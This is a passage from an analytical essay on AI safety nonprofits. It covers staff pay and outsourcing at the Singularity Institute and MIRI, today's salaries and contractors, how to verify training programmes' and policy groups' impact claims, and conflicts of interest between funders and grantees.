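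Crowley's argument is easier to test than Muehlhauser's because nobody has to estimate what an hour of AI safety work is worth. A board can find out how many candidates turned down its offers over pay and how many employees left for better-paid jobs.

### A pay rise or another employee?

One reader objected more specifically that if salaries had once been about 40% of their current level, the institute could have hired two and a half times as many people for the same money. Muehlhauser didn't think they had ever been that low. Cutting salaries from $48,000 back to $36,000 would have paid for only a third more people, though that is still a lot for a small organisation.

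Suppose an organisation employs three equally productive people at $36,000 each and receives another $36,000 a year. It can hire a fourth person or raise the first three to $48,000. The table measures the results in units of what one of the original employees gets done in a year:

| What happens | Work done |
|---|---|
| It hires a fourth person as good as the others | 4.0 |
| It hires a fourth person who gets half as much done | 3.5 |
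| It raises pay, and everyone gets 10% more done | 3.3 |
| It raises pay, and nobody gets more done | 3.0 |
| It hires the half-as-productive person, and one of the original three leaves over pay | 2.5 |

The pay rise is better than hiring an equally good recruit only if it makes each employee at least a third more productive. If the recruit would get half as much done, the rise has to increase productivity by about 17%. For someone who works 60 hours a week, that means saving ten hours, which taxis alone are unlikely to do. The required gain is smaller if the recruit would need a lot of supervision or cost extra in office space and insurance.

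Keeping people makes a much bigger difference. In the last row, the organisation gets less work done by hiring somebody than it would have by raising everyone's pay. These invented numbers support Crowley's reason for higher pay better than Muehlhauser's. A reader asked whether raising salaries even further would make staff more productive. The same numbers suggest it might, but each further rise probably saves less time than the last, and once nobody is likely to leave over money, another hire becomes the better choice.

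### Paying other people to write papers

Muehlhauser applied the same reasoning to research. Before September 2011, the institute's staff did nearly all of its work themselves. By May 2012, it was outsourcing most of that work so that staff could concentrate on what only they could do. Muehlhauser had a dozen papers in development. He directed each step and planned to write the final drafts, but expected to put in only 5% to 20% of the total hours.

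He explained the problem in a LessWrong post, *Is community-collaborative article production possible?* When he arrived, he found enough material for 30 to 60 papers in blog posts, mailing lists and people's heads, but nobody had written it up properly. One academic article could take 150 to 800 hours, so writing a dozen himself would have taken between seven months and three years of 60-hour weeks, with no time left to run the institute. If he did only 5% to 20% of the work, he would need 90 to 1,920 hours, so the plan was at least possible.

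The Singularity Institute split research, editing and typesetting into separate jobs. Its remote researchers searched the academic literature and summarised what they found. They started at $14 an hour and had to be available for at least 20 hours a week, but they didn't need qualifications. *The Singularity Institute is hiring remote editors* offered the same starting rate to people who could polish second drafts. *The Singularity Institute is hiring* advertised for people to typeset the institute's publications.

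Muehlhauser also proposed a contest. A staff member would choose a topic and write an abstract, and a paid researcher would summarise the literature. LessWrong readers would then have a month to write a full draft, with prizes of $1,200, $500 and $200. The best entrants would get comments and three weeks to revise. An experienced writer would improve the winning draft, borrowing good passages from the others, before staff and an editor finished it. He hoped this would cut staff time to between 50 and 150 hours per paper.

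Outsourcing a long paper could cut staff time from 800 hours to 150, saving about $10,000 at Muehlhauser's own hourly rate. For a short paper, cutting 150 hours to 50 would save about $1,500. That is less than the $1,900 in prizes, and the institute would still have to pay the researcher, the writer and the editor. Outsourcing a short paper would make sense only if the staff had something much more valuable to do.

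Several readers objected to the contest because most entrants would work for nothing. One said contests exploit people's tendency to notice a big prize and ignore the small chance of winning it. Another reader disagreed. He had entered an earlier contest on nutrition just after leaving school, expecting to make about $34 an hour. He made $20, which was still more than he could have earned in a part-time job in his small town. But he was one of the winners, so his experience doesn't address the complaint about entrants who go unpaid. Someone else suggested limiting the number of entrants and paying everyone whose work met a fixed standard, which would have removed most of the risk of working for nothing.

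The institute had already been careless with applicants' time. For one assignment, 41 people expressed interest, 16 completed a test article, and about two got work. At least one of the others had heard nothing almost a month after the deadline, and was reluctant to spend another 20 to 40 hours on a contest entry. A reviewer apologized and gave him feedback in the comments. Muehlhauser, posting as lukeprog, later concluded that the test had screened out too many capable people. By December 2012, he had hired a few researchers but was still looking for more.

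### Checking the work and sharing the credit

An organisation that buys research by the hour has to know whether it is getting what it paid for. The Singularity Institute's remote workers filled in online timesheets and described the work they had done. According to *The Singularity Institute is hiring*, this was enough to catch serious misreporting, but not to measure each person's effectiveness. Such timesheets are probably adequate for typesetting, where anyone can see the finished page, but they are much weaker for a literature search, because a supervisor who hasn't read the literature can't easily tell what the researcher has missed.

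Work is safer to outsource when somebody else can check it. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter, two researchers from the Singularity Institute, searched for published predictions about AI and assembled a database of 257. Two other people then analysed it and found that many forecasters, whatever year they were writing in, expected AI 15 to 25 years later, according to the institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012). A reader could look up any of the predictions and check whether Wang and Potter had recorded it correctly.

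Authorship was harder to arrange. Under the contest plan, the authors would be the staff member who supplied the idea, the contest winner and the researcher who summarised the literature. The experienced writer who rebuilt the draft wasn't included, despite possibly having done more of the writing than anyone else. Other contestants would only be thanked, unless the institute used very large parts of their work. One reader pointed out that every named author should first see the final version and have the right to withdraw, because co-authors are normally responsible for all the claims in a paper.

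Donors also needed to know who had done which work, since Karnofsky had questioned the staff's ability. A dozen papers with Muehlhauser's name on them would have shown that he could organise research, a valuable skill in a director, but would have been weaker evidence that the institute employed good researchers.

The larger risk was that knowledge would stay with the contractors. A person who spends a month reading about a subject learns many things that don't fit into a summary, and that knowledge leaves with them when the contract ends. Giving outsiders the background they need also takes a lot of time. One volunteer with new results in decision theory said he hated writing them up as an academic article. Muehlhauser offered to have others do it, but admitted that he would first need to talk with the volunteer enough to understand the results.

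He had the same problem when he asked outside experts for advice on running the institute. The right decision often depended on thousands of details about its work that he couldn't explain to them. In *Useful Outsourcing Is Hard*, Gwern writes that outsourcing is hard because overhead, friction and missing context can make even a very capable helper useless. This view carries some weight because the institute had presented Gwern's research as the model for people applying to be remote researchers.

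When a reader asked why the institute's staff couldn't all work remotely from cheaper places, they replied that they had tried to rely on video calls and found that regular contact in person mattered. That could be compatible with sending most of the work to remote collaborators, since a literature search needs less discussion than a strategy does. But it suggests that less of the institute's work could be done outside the office than Muehlhauser hoped.

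Some critics thought the institute should have started outsourcing years earlier. One argued that a group so concerned with using its time well should have noticed much sooner that others could do some of its work more cheaply. Muehlhauser agreed that the delay reflected badly on the institute, which could have afforded to contract out papers earlier.

The critics were right about outsourcing typesetting and literature searches, but less clearly right about whole papers. Outsourcing saves time only if somebody keeps checking that the work is getting done, and the institute had already struggled to get a paper written this way. An outside author agreed to write about philanthropy and AI risk but never delivered, and a second author hadn't finished it either when the institute reported on the project.

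### What became of the papers

The most ambitious contract was for an account of timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's theory of how to make choices when others can predict what you will do. The institute considered the theory a major breakthrough but had never explained it in a way most specialists could follow. It gave the philosopher Rachael Briggs a $20,000 grant to write an introduction for a leading philosophy journal. *The Philosopher's Annual*, which selects the best philosophy articles of each year, had twice chosen Briggs's papers on decision theory.

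The grant equalled five months of Muehlhauser's salary, and its size surprised several readers. He replied that Briggs had to condense about 200 pages of material into 20 or 30, which would take many months. One reader had written a report for the US Department of Defense that cost $2,000 a page, at least twice as much per page as Briggs's paper. Another thought that a single paper by Briggs would attract more attention from philosophers than dozens by other people. On that view, the institute was paying for Briggs's reputation as well as the writing, and no cheaper contractor could have supplied that reputation.

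A reader asked what would happen if Briggs decided that the theory was wrong. Muehlhauser said that anyone who made an argument clear enough to attack had done at least half of the institute's work. That was the right attitude for a funder, and it gave the institute a better outside test than a writer who already agreed with it could have. Others worried about the requirement to publish in one of a few selected journals, since even a good paper can spend years in review. Another suggestion was a paper prize open to several disciplines, which would have reached people the institute had never heard of but required them to work without any promise of pay.

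People at MIRI later wrote at least two accounts of the subject themselves. Alex Altair wrote one while he was a research fellow there. MIRI called it shorter and more precise than Yudkowsky's paper, though Yudkowsky's covered more topics. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, by MIRI researchers Soares and Fallenstein (2015), discusses the faults of two standard theories and suggests where to look for a better one. These papers show that the institute could eventually do this kind of writing itself, once it had hired people who understood the material, but they don't prove that the contract with Briggs was a mistake.

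*SI is looking to hire someone to finish a decision theory* advertised for a person who could spend at least 20 hours a week helping to complete an introduction that Muehlhauser had begun. He planned the reverse for his papers, which others would start and he would finish.

The wider publishing drive had mixed results. In 2012 Muehlhauser said the institute's research fellows and associates had eight peer-reviewed publications forthcoming that year, compared with five in total from 2000 to 2011. Only four of the eight came out in 2012, but four conference papers that weren't on his list brought the year's total to eight. Kaj Sotala, whom the institute hired as a research fellow only late in the year, wrote or co-wrote three of the eight.

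Muehlhauser had co-written two of the papers on the list, and both slipped to 2013. His list of articles due that year named those two and one more, well short of the dozen he had described, although it ended with "and others". Journals and book editors caused some of the delay. Outsourcing can reduce the time it takes to write a paper, but not the wait for reviewers.

By the end of 2013, MIRI had decided to stop running large strategic research projects itself, according to its *2013 in review* (2014). Instead, it would write up what was already known and describe open questions for others to study. That year it published four papers on strategy and related topics without going through a journal.

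MIRI's staff also spent more than 100 hours commenting on drafts of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which later won over people MIRI had failed to reach. If the comments helped the book even slightly, they may have done more for MIRI's cause than anything it paid contractors to write, though the book might have been equally successful without them.

MIRI continued to use contractors for smaller jobs. In *Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI)*, Naik describes starting contract work under Muehlhauser on 15 January 2014. One project was a quick survey of where the world's computing power was located, and Muehlhauser published a post based on it on 28 February. The survey was much easier to manage than a philosophy paper because the question was narrow, the deadline was short, and Muehlhauser, who supervised the work, would use the answer himself.

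### What the jobs pay now

Salaries have risen far above the level readers argued about in 2012. In its 2023 critique of Redwood, Omega estimated that a junior to mid-level research engineer there earned $150,000 to $250,000. Muehlhauser's 2012 salary of $48,000 as an executive director was worth about $64,000 in 2023 dollars, less than half the bottom of that range.

| Who | Year | Yearly pay |
|---|---|---|
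| Most Singularity Institute staff | 2012 | $42,000–$48,000 |
| Yudkowsky | 2012 | about $80,000 |
| New graduates of a good college, by one reader's estimate | 2012 | $60,000–$80,000 or more |
| Academic researcher in the San Francisco Bay Area | 2023 | $40,000–$50,000 |
| Junior to mid-level engineer at Redwood | 2023 | $150,000–$250,000 |
| Comparable researcher at an AI company | 2023 | $200,000–$500,000 |
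| Barnes, chief executive of METR, including pay from a related organisation | 2024 | $248,374 |

Omega, the source of the 2023 figures, wrote that Redwood paid two to three times as much as academic labs, but its own ranges imply a ratio of between three and six. The comparison also needs care because the academic figure is closer to a PhD student's stipend than to an experienced scientist's salary. Universities often pay the professor who leads the lab, so a donor to an academic group may get senior supervision that a nonprofit would have to pay for.

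Researchers' salaries were also only part of Redwood's costs. Omega calculated that about $6.6 million of Redwood's yearly funding went to its own research and operations, with the rest going to Constellation. At its peak Redwood had 15 researchers, not counting interns. Even if each had earned $250,000, their pay would have come to $3.75 million. Computing, other staff and training programmes presumably accounted for much of the difference.

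AI companies are a more useful comparison because many of these people would otherwise work there. A Redwood engineer in the middle of the pay range earned $200,000, about 43% less than the $350,000 in the middle of the company range. In 2012, a new graduate who took $48,000 from the Singularity Institute instead of $60,000 to $80,000 elsewhere gave up 20% to 40%. By this rough measure, nonprofit salaries have risen a lot, but the proportion of pay that staff give up hasn't shrunk. Companies can also offer shares, which a charity can't.

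More recent tax returns show similar pay. Barnes's total for 2024 was about equal to the top of Omega's range for a mid-level engineer at Redwood, although she ran an entire organisation. MIRI spent roughly $4.3 million on salaries and executive pay in 2024, about two-thirds of its total spending. Such a high share is normal for a research group, which buys little besides people's time and computing.

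Researchers are drawn to companies by access to advanced models as well as by pay. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, the AI researcher David Krueger says many people feel they have to work in industry to study the most advanced models. According to the article, some company employees have hardly more access than academics do. But a researcher who expects better access at a company may turn down a nonprofit whatever it pays. In that case, a larger computing budget or an agreement with a developer on model access might help recruitment more than another $50,000 in salary.

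The choice between raising pay and hiring another person has also changed since 2012, because several large nonprofits now have plenty of money. Redwood had 12 full-time staff in mid-2025, and its new grant is about $35 million a year. Paying those 12 people an extra $100,000 each would cost $1.2 million, about 3% of the yearly grant. If suitable people are scarcer than money, the objection that the money for raises could pay for another hire is much weaker for Redwood than it was for the Singularity Institute.

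Higher pay doesn't always help the field, though. AI safety gains a researcher when a nonprofit hires an engineer from a bank or an advertising company, but hiring one from another AI safety nonprofit leaves a vacancy there, and that group may have to raise its own salaries to fill it. Donors who support both could end up paying more for the same research. A well-funded employer can look for this by asking where its recent recruits worked before and where the people who turned it down went instead.

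### Contractors today

AI safety nonprofits still outsource some research, much of which now involves collecting data from people. For its first project, Redwood paid contractors to label passages of text and look for ways to fool its model. METR pays skilled outsiders to attempt some of the tasks it gives to AI agents, so it can compare the agents with people. Epoch commissioned the FrontierMath problems from outside mathematicians.

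These arrangements are partly meant to save staff time, but the outsiders also supply something the staff couldn't, however much time they had. METR would learn little by timing its own task designers, because they already know how to solve the tasks. Epoch couldn't have employed dozens of specialists in different branches of mathematics for a few problems each. Muehlhauser had a weaker reason to outsource his papers, since his own colleagues could have written most of them.

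The main weakness of outsourcing is that organisations tell contractors too little, as many of Epoch's mathematicians and a former Redwood contractor found. Staff can ask a colleague what is going on, but a contractor often knows only one person in the organisation, so it matters more that someone writes down who is funding the work, what it is for and how the contract can end.

Writing also remains a bottleneck. According to Transformer, the time it takes to write papers puts off AI safety researchers who expect human-level AI soon. Muehlhauser made a similar complaint in 2012. A good technical writer could probably still help, but would need to be involved during the research, because it is much harder to reconstruct afterwards why a team tried one experiment and dropped another.

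Many organisations also outsource their payroll and accounts when they start, through fiscal sponsorship by a host charity that usually takes a percentage of their income. At a fee of 7%, a project with an income of $1 million a year would pay $70,000, which is less than a qualified finance manager would cost. At $10 million, the fee would be $700,000, enough to hire several. It makes sense for a new group founded by researchers to start inside another charity and leave later, as FAR.AI did.

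Paying for financial help doesn't guarantee good supervision. The Singularity Institute shared a chief financial officer with two other nonprofits, which cost it about $33,000 a year, according to one insider. People informally expected her to notice and report anything like the 2009 theft, but she gave no warning. An informal expectation is a poor safeguard when someone divides her time between three employers. A contract should say who checks the bank statements, how often, and whom that person tells about a problem.

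AI models can now do some of the work that the institute once offered at $14 an hour, such as finding and summarising papers. Gwern argues that the old difficulties remain, because a model also lacks context and people often don't know which tasks to give it. Somebody still has to explain the question and check the answer. METR and Redwood saved a lot of time by relying on an OpenAI model in their Hugging Face investigation, but they couldn't fully check its work on material they hadn't read.

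Few of these contractors reach the $100,000 threshold for being named in a charity's tax return. Somebody working full-time for a year at $14 an hour would have earned about $29,000, and Briggs's grant was $20,000. The methods section and acknowledgements of a research paper are often more informative, because they may show who labelled the data, who took the tests and how much they were paid.

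## How do organisations describe their achievements, and can the claims be checked?

Researchers normally have to explain in a paper how they got their results, but organisations don't have to do this in an annual review or a fundraising post. Claims that are easy to check can therefore appear beside claims that are not. In its *Impact Report 2025*, Gradient Institute, an Australian nonprofit that studies and advises on AI, lists seats on 12 advisory boards and working groups. It also claims to have shaped 80% of the Australian government's AI guides for industry. An outsider could confirm the seats with a few emails. The claim about the guides is harder to check because it depends on what "shaped" means and on what officials would have written without the institute.

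Sitting on a board is an *activity*, something an organisation does that may or may not lead to anything. Activities, outputs, outcomes and counterfactual impact all need different evidence:

| Kind of claim | Example | What an outsider needs |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | Gradient Institute sits on 12 advisory boards and working groups | Membership lists, or confirmation from the boards |
| Output | The Singularity Institute published eight peer-reviewed papers in 2012 | The papers, and a rule for which ones count |
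| Outcome | Alumni of GovAI's programmes went to Google DeepMind, the US Senate and the UK AI Security Institute | The destinations of all the alumni, including those who found nothing |
| Counterfactual impact | Apollo Research would not exist without MATS | Evidence of what its founders would have done otherwise |

GovAI's statement would be true even if only one person had gone to each place. It still helps applicants see what is possible, but donors need to know which outcomes are typical.

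### The 2012 publication claim

In May 2012 Muehlhauser told Karnofsky that the Singularity Institute had more peer-reviewed publications coming that year than in all past years combined. The claim was about the number of papers published by the end of 2012, so anyone with a list of the institute's papers could check it in January 2013.

Half of the papers Muehlhauser expected didn't appear that year, so the claim turned out to be true only because of the four conference papers he hadn't listed. The total to beat was also low, at five papers in twelve years.

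Peer-reviewed papers were an odd measure for Muehlhauser to choose, because a few months earlier he had argued in *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director* that the institute shouldn't put much effort into mainstream journals. He said that more people read blog posts and early drafts, that reviewers tend to dislike ideas that sound weird, and that authors spend dozens of hours tweaking an article after a journal accepts it, then wait four months to two years for it to appear. He wanted the institute to publish most of its research as blog posts and working papers.

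In March 2011, before he joined the institute, Muehlhauser had argued the opposite, partly because some donors would take it more seriously if it published in journals. The number of papers was therefore partly a measure of how hard the institute was trying to look credible. That wasn't dishonest, because Karnofsky had asked for outside tests of this kind. But by Muehlhauser's own reasoning, the number of papers was weak evidence of how fast the institute was solving its research problems.

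The publication claim came first in his long list of management reforms. In the same discussion, he wrote that as an intern in April 2011 he had felt uncomfortable suggesting that people donate, because he could see the institute from the inside. He wasn't the only one there who felt this way, he wrote, but he now felt comfortable asking for money.

One reader welcomed the openness but pointed out that only Muehlhauser had chosen it, and that his colleagues might have berated him in private. This reader encouraged his colleagues to say publicly whether they approved. Others were struck by how low the standard had been. One compared the institute to a group of non-scientists trying to develop free energy.

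I would call it candour — no outsider could have discovered many of these facts — except that the candour was fairly cheap.

Muehlhauser chose September 2011, the month he joined the staff, as the cutoff, so most of the failures were other people's. A new director has good reason to describe the past as bleak. Donors would learn more from a similar list covering his own first two years.

### Admissions of failure

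In September 2022, Redwood's staff admitted that their first project had fallen well short of its target. They said the model still continued some ordinary prompts with someone getting hurt, even when nobody was trying to trick it. Redwood also added a note to its earlier announcement of the results, acknowledging that the tone had been too positive.

People rarely invent failures, so the admission is strong evidence that the project failed, but much weaker evidence about why. The staff thought poor choices during training might have explained the result, so they didn't conclude that their method couldn't work. The admission fits both Omega's explanation (too little background reading) and Steinhardt's (slowness to change course), but a donor considering the next project would want to know which was right.

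Conjecture, a for-profit AI safety company in London, published a retrospective on its early work. The company had started in late 2021 and raised about $10 million, mostly from investors. The staff thought they had put too much effort into a post that described language models as "simulators" of many possible characters and processes, because experienced researchers hadn't found the idea helpful. They also thought they had spent too much time making their work clear and polished.

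Omega, which assessed Redwood and then Conjecture, gave Conjecture credit for acknowledging mistakes but disagreed about what they were. It found many of the posts hard to understand and thought the research lacked rigour, a problem the staff hadn't discussed. Anyone can read the posts and decide who was right. But too much polish is a fairly flattering fault to admit, and a donor who took the retrospective as a full list of Conjecture's faults could have missed a serious one. Redwood's admission was more informative because Redwood had set a target that it could clearly miss.

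### Training programmes' impact reports

Training programmes should find it easier to show that they are effective, because outsiders can often look up where their graduates work. Laura Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, audited what 17 of them had published. She is an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety and had no stake in any of them. She used AI to find the programmes' figures, then checked each one against the live page.

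None of the 17 programmes had published a comparison with people who didn't take part, and none had chosen its measures of success before a course began. Only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their results. Every programme that mentioned counterfactual impact had assessed it only by asking participants.

MATS was one of the more open organisations. In 2024, 72 alumni of its first four programmes answered a survey, a response rate of 46%. According to MATS, 78% of them were working on alignment or AI control, including 29% who were doing so independently. The share among all the alumni surveyed would be 36% if none of those who didn't reply did such work, and 90% if they all did.

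MATS also corrected a figure after publication. It first reported that 7% of respondents worked on making AI more capable, then lowered this to 1.4% because the original count included people outside the survey's scope. It added that another way of counting would give 4.1%, so readers could judge the correction.

The survey's evidence on counterfactual impact was weaker. MATS reported that 78% of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. Those answers mean different things, and somebody who says "possibly" is claiming little. The most common type of publication was a LessWrong post.

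Thomas-Walters was more interested in another result, that 30% of alumni would have taken part without a stipend. She thought people that motivated were the most likely to have entered the field anyway, so MATS might be presenting its skill at choosing fellows as the effect of the programme. This is a reasonable suspicion, but a keen applicant may still need a mentor or a reference to get into the field.

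MATS surveyed its alumni again in 2025 and received 123 responses. *Where do MATS alumni go?*, an unsigned analysis of the answers, treats the results as an upper bound on the programme's impact because engaged and successful alumni were more likely to reply. In 2024 MATS said it was also researching where each alumnus went, mostly from public information. MATS now advertises an 80% placement rate, which is more credible if it comes from that research than from another voluntary survey.

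BlueDot advertises that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles" within six months. Thomas-Walters found no definition of an impactful role, no number of graduates and no method. BlueDot also claims more than 10,000 alumni and says the AI safety field has only a few thousand people. If the 25% applied to all alumni, they would have found more than 2,500 roles, a large share of the field. The figure must cover only some graduates, or many of the roles must be outside AI safety. 25% is also a high rate to attribute to courses that last 25 to 40 hours.

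Other programmes measure how much participants enjoyed them. ARENA teaches machine-learning skills for AI safety in five-week courses in London. Participants gave its sixth course an average of 8.9 out of 10 in autumn 2025, its seventh 9.7 in early 2026, and its eighth 8.8 that summer. ARENA judged all three successful by its own criteria, which include speeding up participants' move into AI safety. High ratings suggest that the teaching is good, but they don't measure whether participants go on to work in the field.

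### An outside assessment of AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp, which puts newcomers into research teams with a mentor, was the only programme in the audit that had commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full. Sam Holton and Misha Yagudin, in *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, looked up the publications of 101 people from three online camps. They also ran a survey, which 24 of 249 people answered. Their estimates of how many participants the camp had turned into AI safety researchers varied widely:

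| How they counted | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| First AI publication came after the camp, not counting camp projects | 21 of 101 | 20.8% |
| Survey respondents who called the camp pivotal | 4 of 24 | 16.7% |
| As in the first row, without people who already had related research experience | 8 of 101 | 7.9% |
| As in the second row, assuming the camp was pivotal for nobody who didn't reply | 4 of 249 | 1.6% |

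Holton considered 7.9% the most reasonable figure and estimated, with 70% confidence, that the rate was 5–10%. The eight people counted in that figure might have changed direction without the camp, since nobody compared them with similar people who hadn't attended. The figure could also be too low, because counting publications misses anyone who went into policy or engineering and never published.

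The camp's organisers paid for the assessment by Arb Research, whose directors had attended the camp. Holton had no such connection and worked independently, though the directors and organisers could comment on a draft. His example of a typical researcher produced by the camp was Gavin Leech, a co-founder of Arb. One of the organisers later agreed that people should treat the findings with some scepticism. The assessment is still more useful than most, because readers can see the conflicts of interest and the least flattering estimate.

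Organisations can leave out detail about their achievements when they ask for money. In a fundraising post, AI Safety Camp quoted a preliminary cost of $12,000 to $30,000 per new researcher, while the range in the full assessment was $6,000 to $60,000.

Kidd replied to Thomas-Walters that the camp had commissioned the work because its fundraising was going badly, and that richer programmes had less reason to do so. He added that Coefficient had investigated MATS's impact in detail several times but never shared the results. Those investigations may have helped Coefficient, but applicants and smaller donors can't learn from them. The audit did prompt ML4Good, another training programme, to publish an assessment it had previously used only in a funding application. That assessment had no comparison group either, but ML4Good said it would aim to include one for its next course.

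### How 80 placements can shrink

An invented example shows why a comparison group matters. Suppose a programme has 100 graduates, and 80 of them work in AI safety eighteen months later. The programme also looks up 100 applicants who narrowly missed a place and finds that 60 of them work in AI safety too. Finally, it asks employers whom they would have hired otherwise:

| Step | People |
|---|---|
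| Graduates working in AI safety | 80 |
| Would probably have entered the field anyway | −60 |
| Extra people in the field | 20 |
| Took jobs that someone equally good would have filled | −12 |
| Net gain | 8 |

The programme could truthfully advertise an 80% placement rate, although it had added only eight people to the field. Eight may be an overestimate, because the graduates were probably slightly stronger applicants and might have done better even without training. It could also be an underestimate, if the candidates who lost those 12 jobs found other useful work in AI safety.

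The table also leaves out how much the programme speeds people up. If it helped half of the 60 people start six months earlier, it added 15 years of work, about as much as eight extra people would do in two years. Kidd says MATS's main goal is to speed people up. In its 2024 survey, 10% of alumni said MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and another 14% said by one to six months.

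Thomas-Walters proposed a practical way to make this comparison. Most programmes score their applicants, and people just above and just below the cut-off should be almost equally good. If those just above it do much better later, the programme probably caused the difference. Researchers call this a *regression discontinuity design*. Programmes could use old application scores and public career information, though they would need past applicants' consent or another legal basis for using the data.

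Small samples are the main difficulty. If 80% of 30 admitted applicants and 60% of 30 rejected ones entered the field, the programme's effect could plausibly be anything from −3 to 43 percentage points. With 100 people in each group, the range would narrow to 8 to 32 points. Thomas-Walters therefore suggested combining data from several programmes. Another difficulty is that many rejected applicants may attend a rival programme, in which case the study would compare two kinds of training instead of training with none.

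Someone who had worked with ML4Good objected that the best three participants in a group of 15 often had more impact than the other 12 combined, and that a comparison near the cut-off would leave those three out. Thomas-Walters answered that the strongest applicants were also the most likely to succeed without help. She is probably right about their chances of getting a job. But introducing two people who then start an important organisation may matter more than dozens of ordinary placements, and this design could easily miss it.

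Another commenter wanted MATS to choose at random among its best applicants for one round. Kidd objected that time was short and that MATS depends on volunteer mentors, who choose their own fellows. His objection to random selection is reasonable, but as Thomas-Walters pointed out, MATS could study past applicants without changing any decisions. It could publish its method before looking at the data, to avoid suspicion that it was releasing only favourable results.

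### Claims of influence on policy

Policy groups usually try to influence one decision by one government, and many other people are trying to influence it too. They can't compare the result with decisions by many other governments that narrowly missed getting their advice.

Claims like Gradient Institute's 80% figure are hard to judge because someone who drafts a whole guide and someone who corrects a paragraph could both claim to have shaped it. On its website, the institute also says that it "shaped" Australia's national AI guidance in 2025, but this only repeats its own claim. Independent support could come from acknowledgements in the guides or from the officials who wrote them. Government contract records could also show whether officials paid the institute to help. A contract would be good evidence that the institute took part, but another adviser might have given the same advice.

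ControlAI's claim about its coalition of UK lawmakers is easier to confirm because signing a statement is a specific public act, and the separate assessment of its outreach counted enough signatories to support the claim. The signatures don't show that the campaign has changed a law, and a politician risks much less by signing a statement than by voting against their party.

Parliament's records would allow a stricter test. A researcher could count how often lawmakers raised the subject before and after meeting ControlAI, and compare the change with that among similar colleagues it hadn't yet approached. ControlAI presumably meets the most receptive people first, which would make its influence look larger than it is. It could avoid this by pairing similar lawmakers and tossing a coin to decide which to contact first.

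## How far can funders and critics be trusted as judges?

Most donors can't survey MATS's alumni or search Parliament's records themselves. They rely on someone who has looked more closely, usually a large funder or a critic who has published an assessment. Funders usually have more information than critics, but they often know the people they are judging. Some critics publish anonymously.

### Open Philanthropy's ties to Redwood

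By March 2023 Redwood had received just over $21 million, $20 million of it from Open Philanthropy. The first $10 million grant came in 2021, when Redwood had little to be judged on except its founders' reputations.

Omega's critique listed several ties between Redwood and Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, was one of Redwood's four board members. Another board member was married to an Open Philanthropy grantmaker, and two of Redwood's leaders had current or past relationships with a different grantmaker there. Many of Open Philanthropy's staff also worked from Constellation, and Open Philanthropy paid Redwood for the space.

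Omega thought these ties might partly explain why such a young organisation had received so much money. It estimated that Redwood had 3.5 times the funding of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley, but not 3.5 times the output. This ratio seems to include the third of Redwood's money that went to Constellation. Redwood spent about $6.6 million a year on its own work and the Berkeley group spent about $3 million, so a fairer ratio is 2.2. When Thomas pointed out the same problem with another figure, Omega told readers to use $14 million instead of $20 million.

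One commenter replied that funders normally take board seats and that doing so is responsible. Investors in FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, had been criticized for not having any. Omega said it would answer this point separately.

The commenter is right that a board seat lets a funder read the accounts and question the chief executive. But it also gave Karnofsky conflicting duties, because as a director he owed loyalty to Redwood, while at Open Philanthropy he had to consider whether other groups deserved the money more. The usual solution is to stay out of the funder's decision about the grant. The oversight defence also applies only to the board seat, not to being married to a grantee's director.

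Another reader asked whether the relationships had overlapped with the grants, and whether the grantmakers involved could have influenced those grants. Both questions matter. A relationship that began after a grant, for example, couldn't have affected it. Thomas's reply to the critique didn't address conflicts of interest.

Open Philanthropy told readers more when it gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Its page about the grant disclosed that two OpenAI researchers advised Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to the sister of one of them. The disclosure let readers decide how much to discount Open Philanthropy's judgement, though the conflict of interest remained.

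### Better information and more bias

A grantmaker who has lunch with a group's researchers may hear about a failed project months before anyone writes it up. The grantmaker may also like the researchers and want them to succeed. An invented example shows how this contact can both inform the grantmaker's judgment and bias it.

Suppose a grantmaker can fund only one of two groups and scores both out of ten. Group A deserves 6 and Group B deserves 7. Someone who knows a group well scores it to within half a point, while anyone else may be off by up to two points either way, with every score in that range equally likely. A friend of Group A also gives it an extra point without meaning to. Nobody knows Group B well.

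| Who scores the groups | Group A's score | Group B's score | Chance that Group B wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| A friend of Group A | 6.5 to 7.5 | 5 to 9 | 50% |
| A stranger to both | 4 to 8 | 5 to 9 | 72% |
| Someone who knows Group A well but isn't a friend | 5.5 to 6.5 | 5 to 9 | 75% |

The friend knows more than the stranger but chooses the better group less often. If the friendship added only a tenth of a point, the friend would do slightly better than the stranger. If both groups were friends, both would get the extra point and their ranking wouldn't change. The risk of choosing the worse group is greatest when a funder compares a group it knows with one it doesn't.

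A sensible arrangement is for the friend to share what they know and for someone else to decide. Coefficient requires a second person to approve each grant, which can work this way, but only if that person doesn't have the same tie.

Closeness also affects which groups a funder considers. Steinhardt complained that Open Philanthropy hadn't funded some academics whom he considered obvious choices, and he suspected a bias against academia. A grantmaker there replied that nobody had rejected them. The grantmaker had been busy with applications from groups that had lost money when FTX collapsed, and had been slow to contact the people Steinhardt suggested. This is believable, but such delays still favor groups that share an office with their funder, because they don't have to wait to be contacted.

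Nanda doubted that Redwood's funding had left less for other groups, because he thought Open Philanthropy had more money than it knew how to spend. Steinhardt answered that grantmakers' time was scarce, and that Redwood had probably taken more of it than most grantees. His answer is convincing, and it means a favoured group can crowd out others even when the funder has money left over.

### Where grantmakers come from

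In June 2025 the head of the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), a US advocacy group, argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that AI safety grantmakers came from too narrow a range of backgrounds. He had looked up the grantmaking staff at Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. He found essentially nobody working on AI safety at these funders who had made grants at a mainstream foundation. He described a typical career as going from AI safety research to a small effective altruism organisation and then to grantmaking.

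He thought this mattered because AI safety grantmakers, like the organisations they fund, have no feedback loop to learn from. He therefore wanted the grantmakers to borrow methods that some foundations had spent decades developing. He counted four people with a research background for every political advocate on the grantmaking teams, and suspected this was why research got most of the money.

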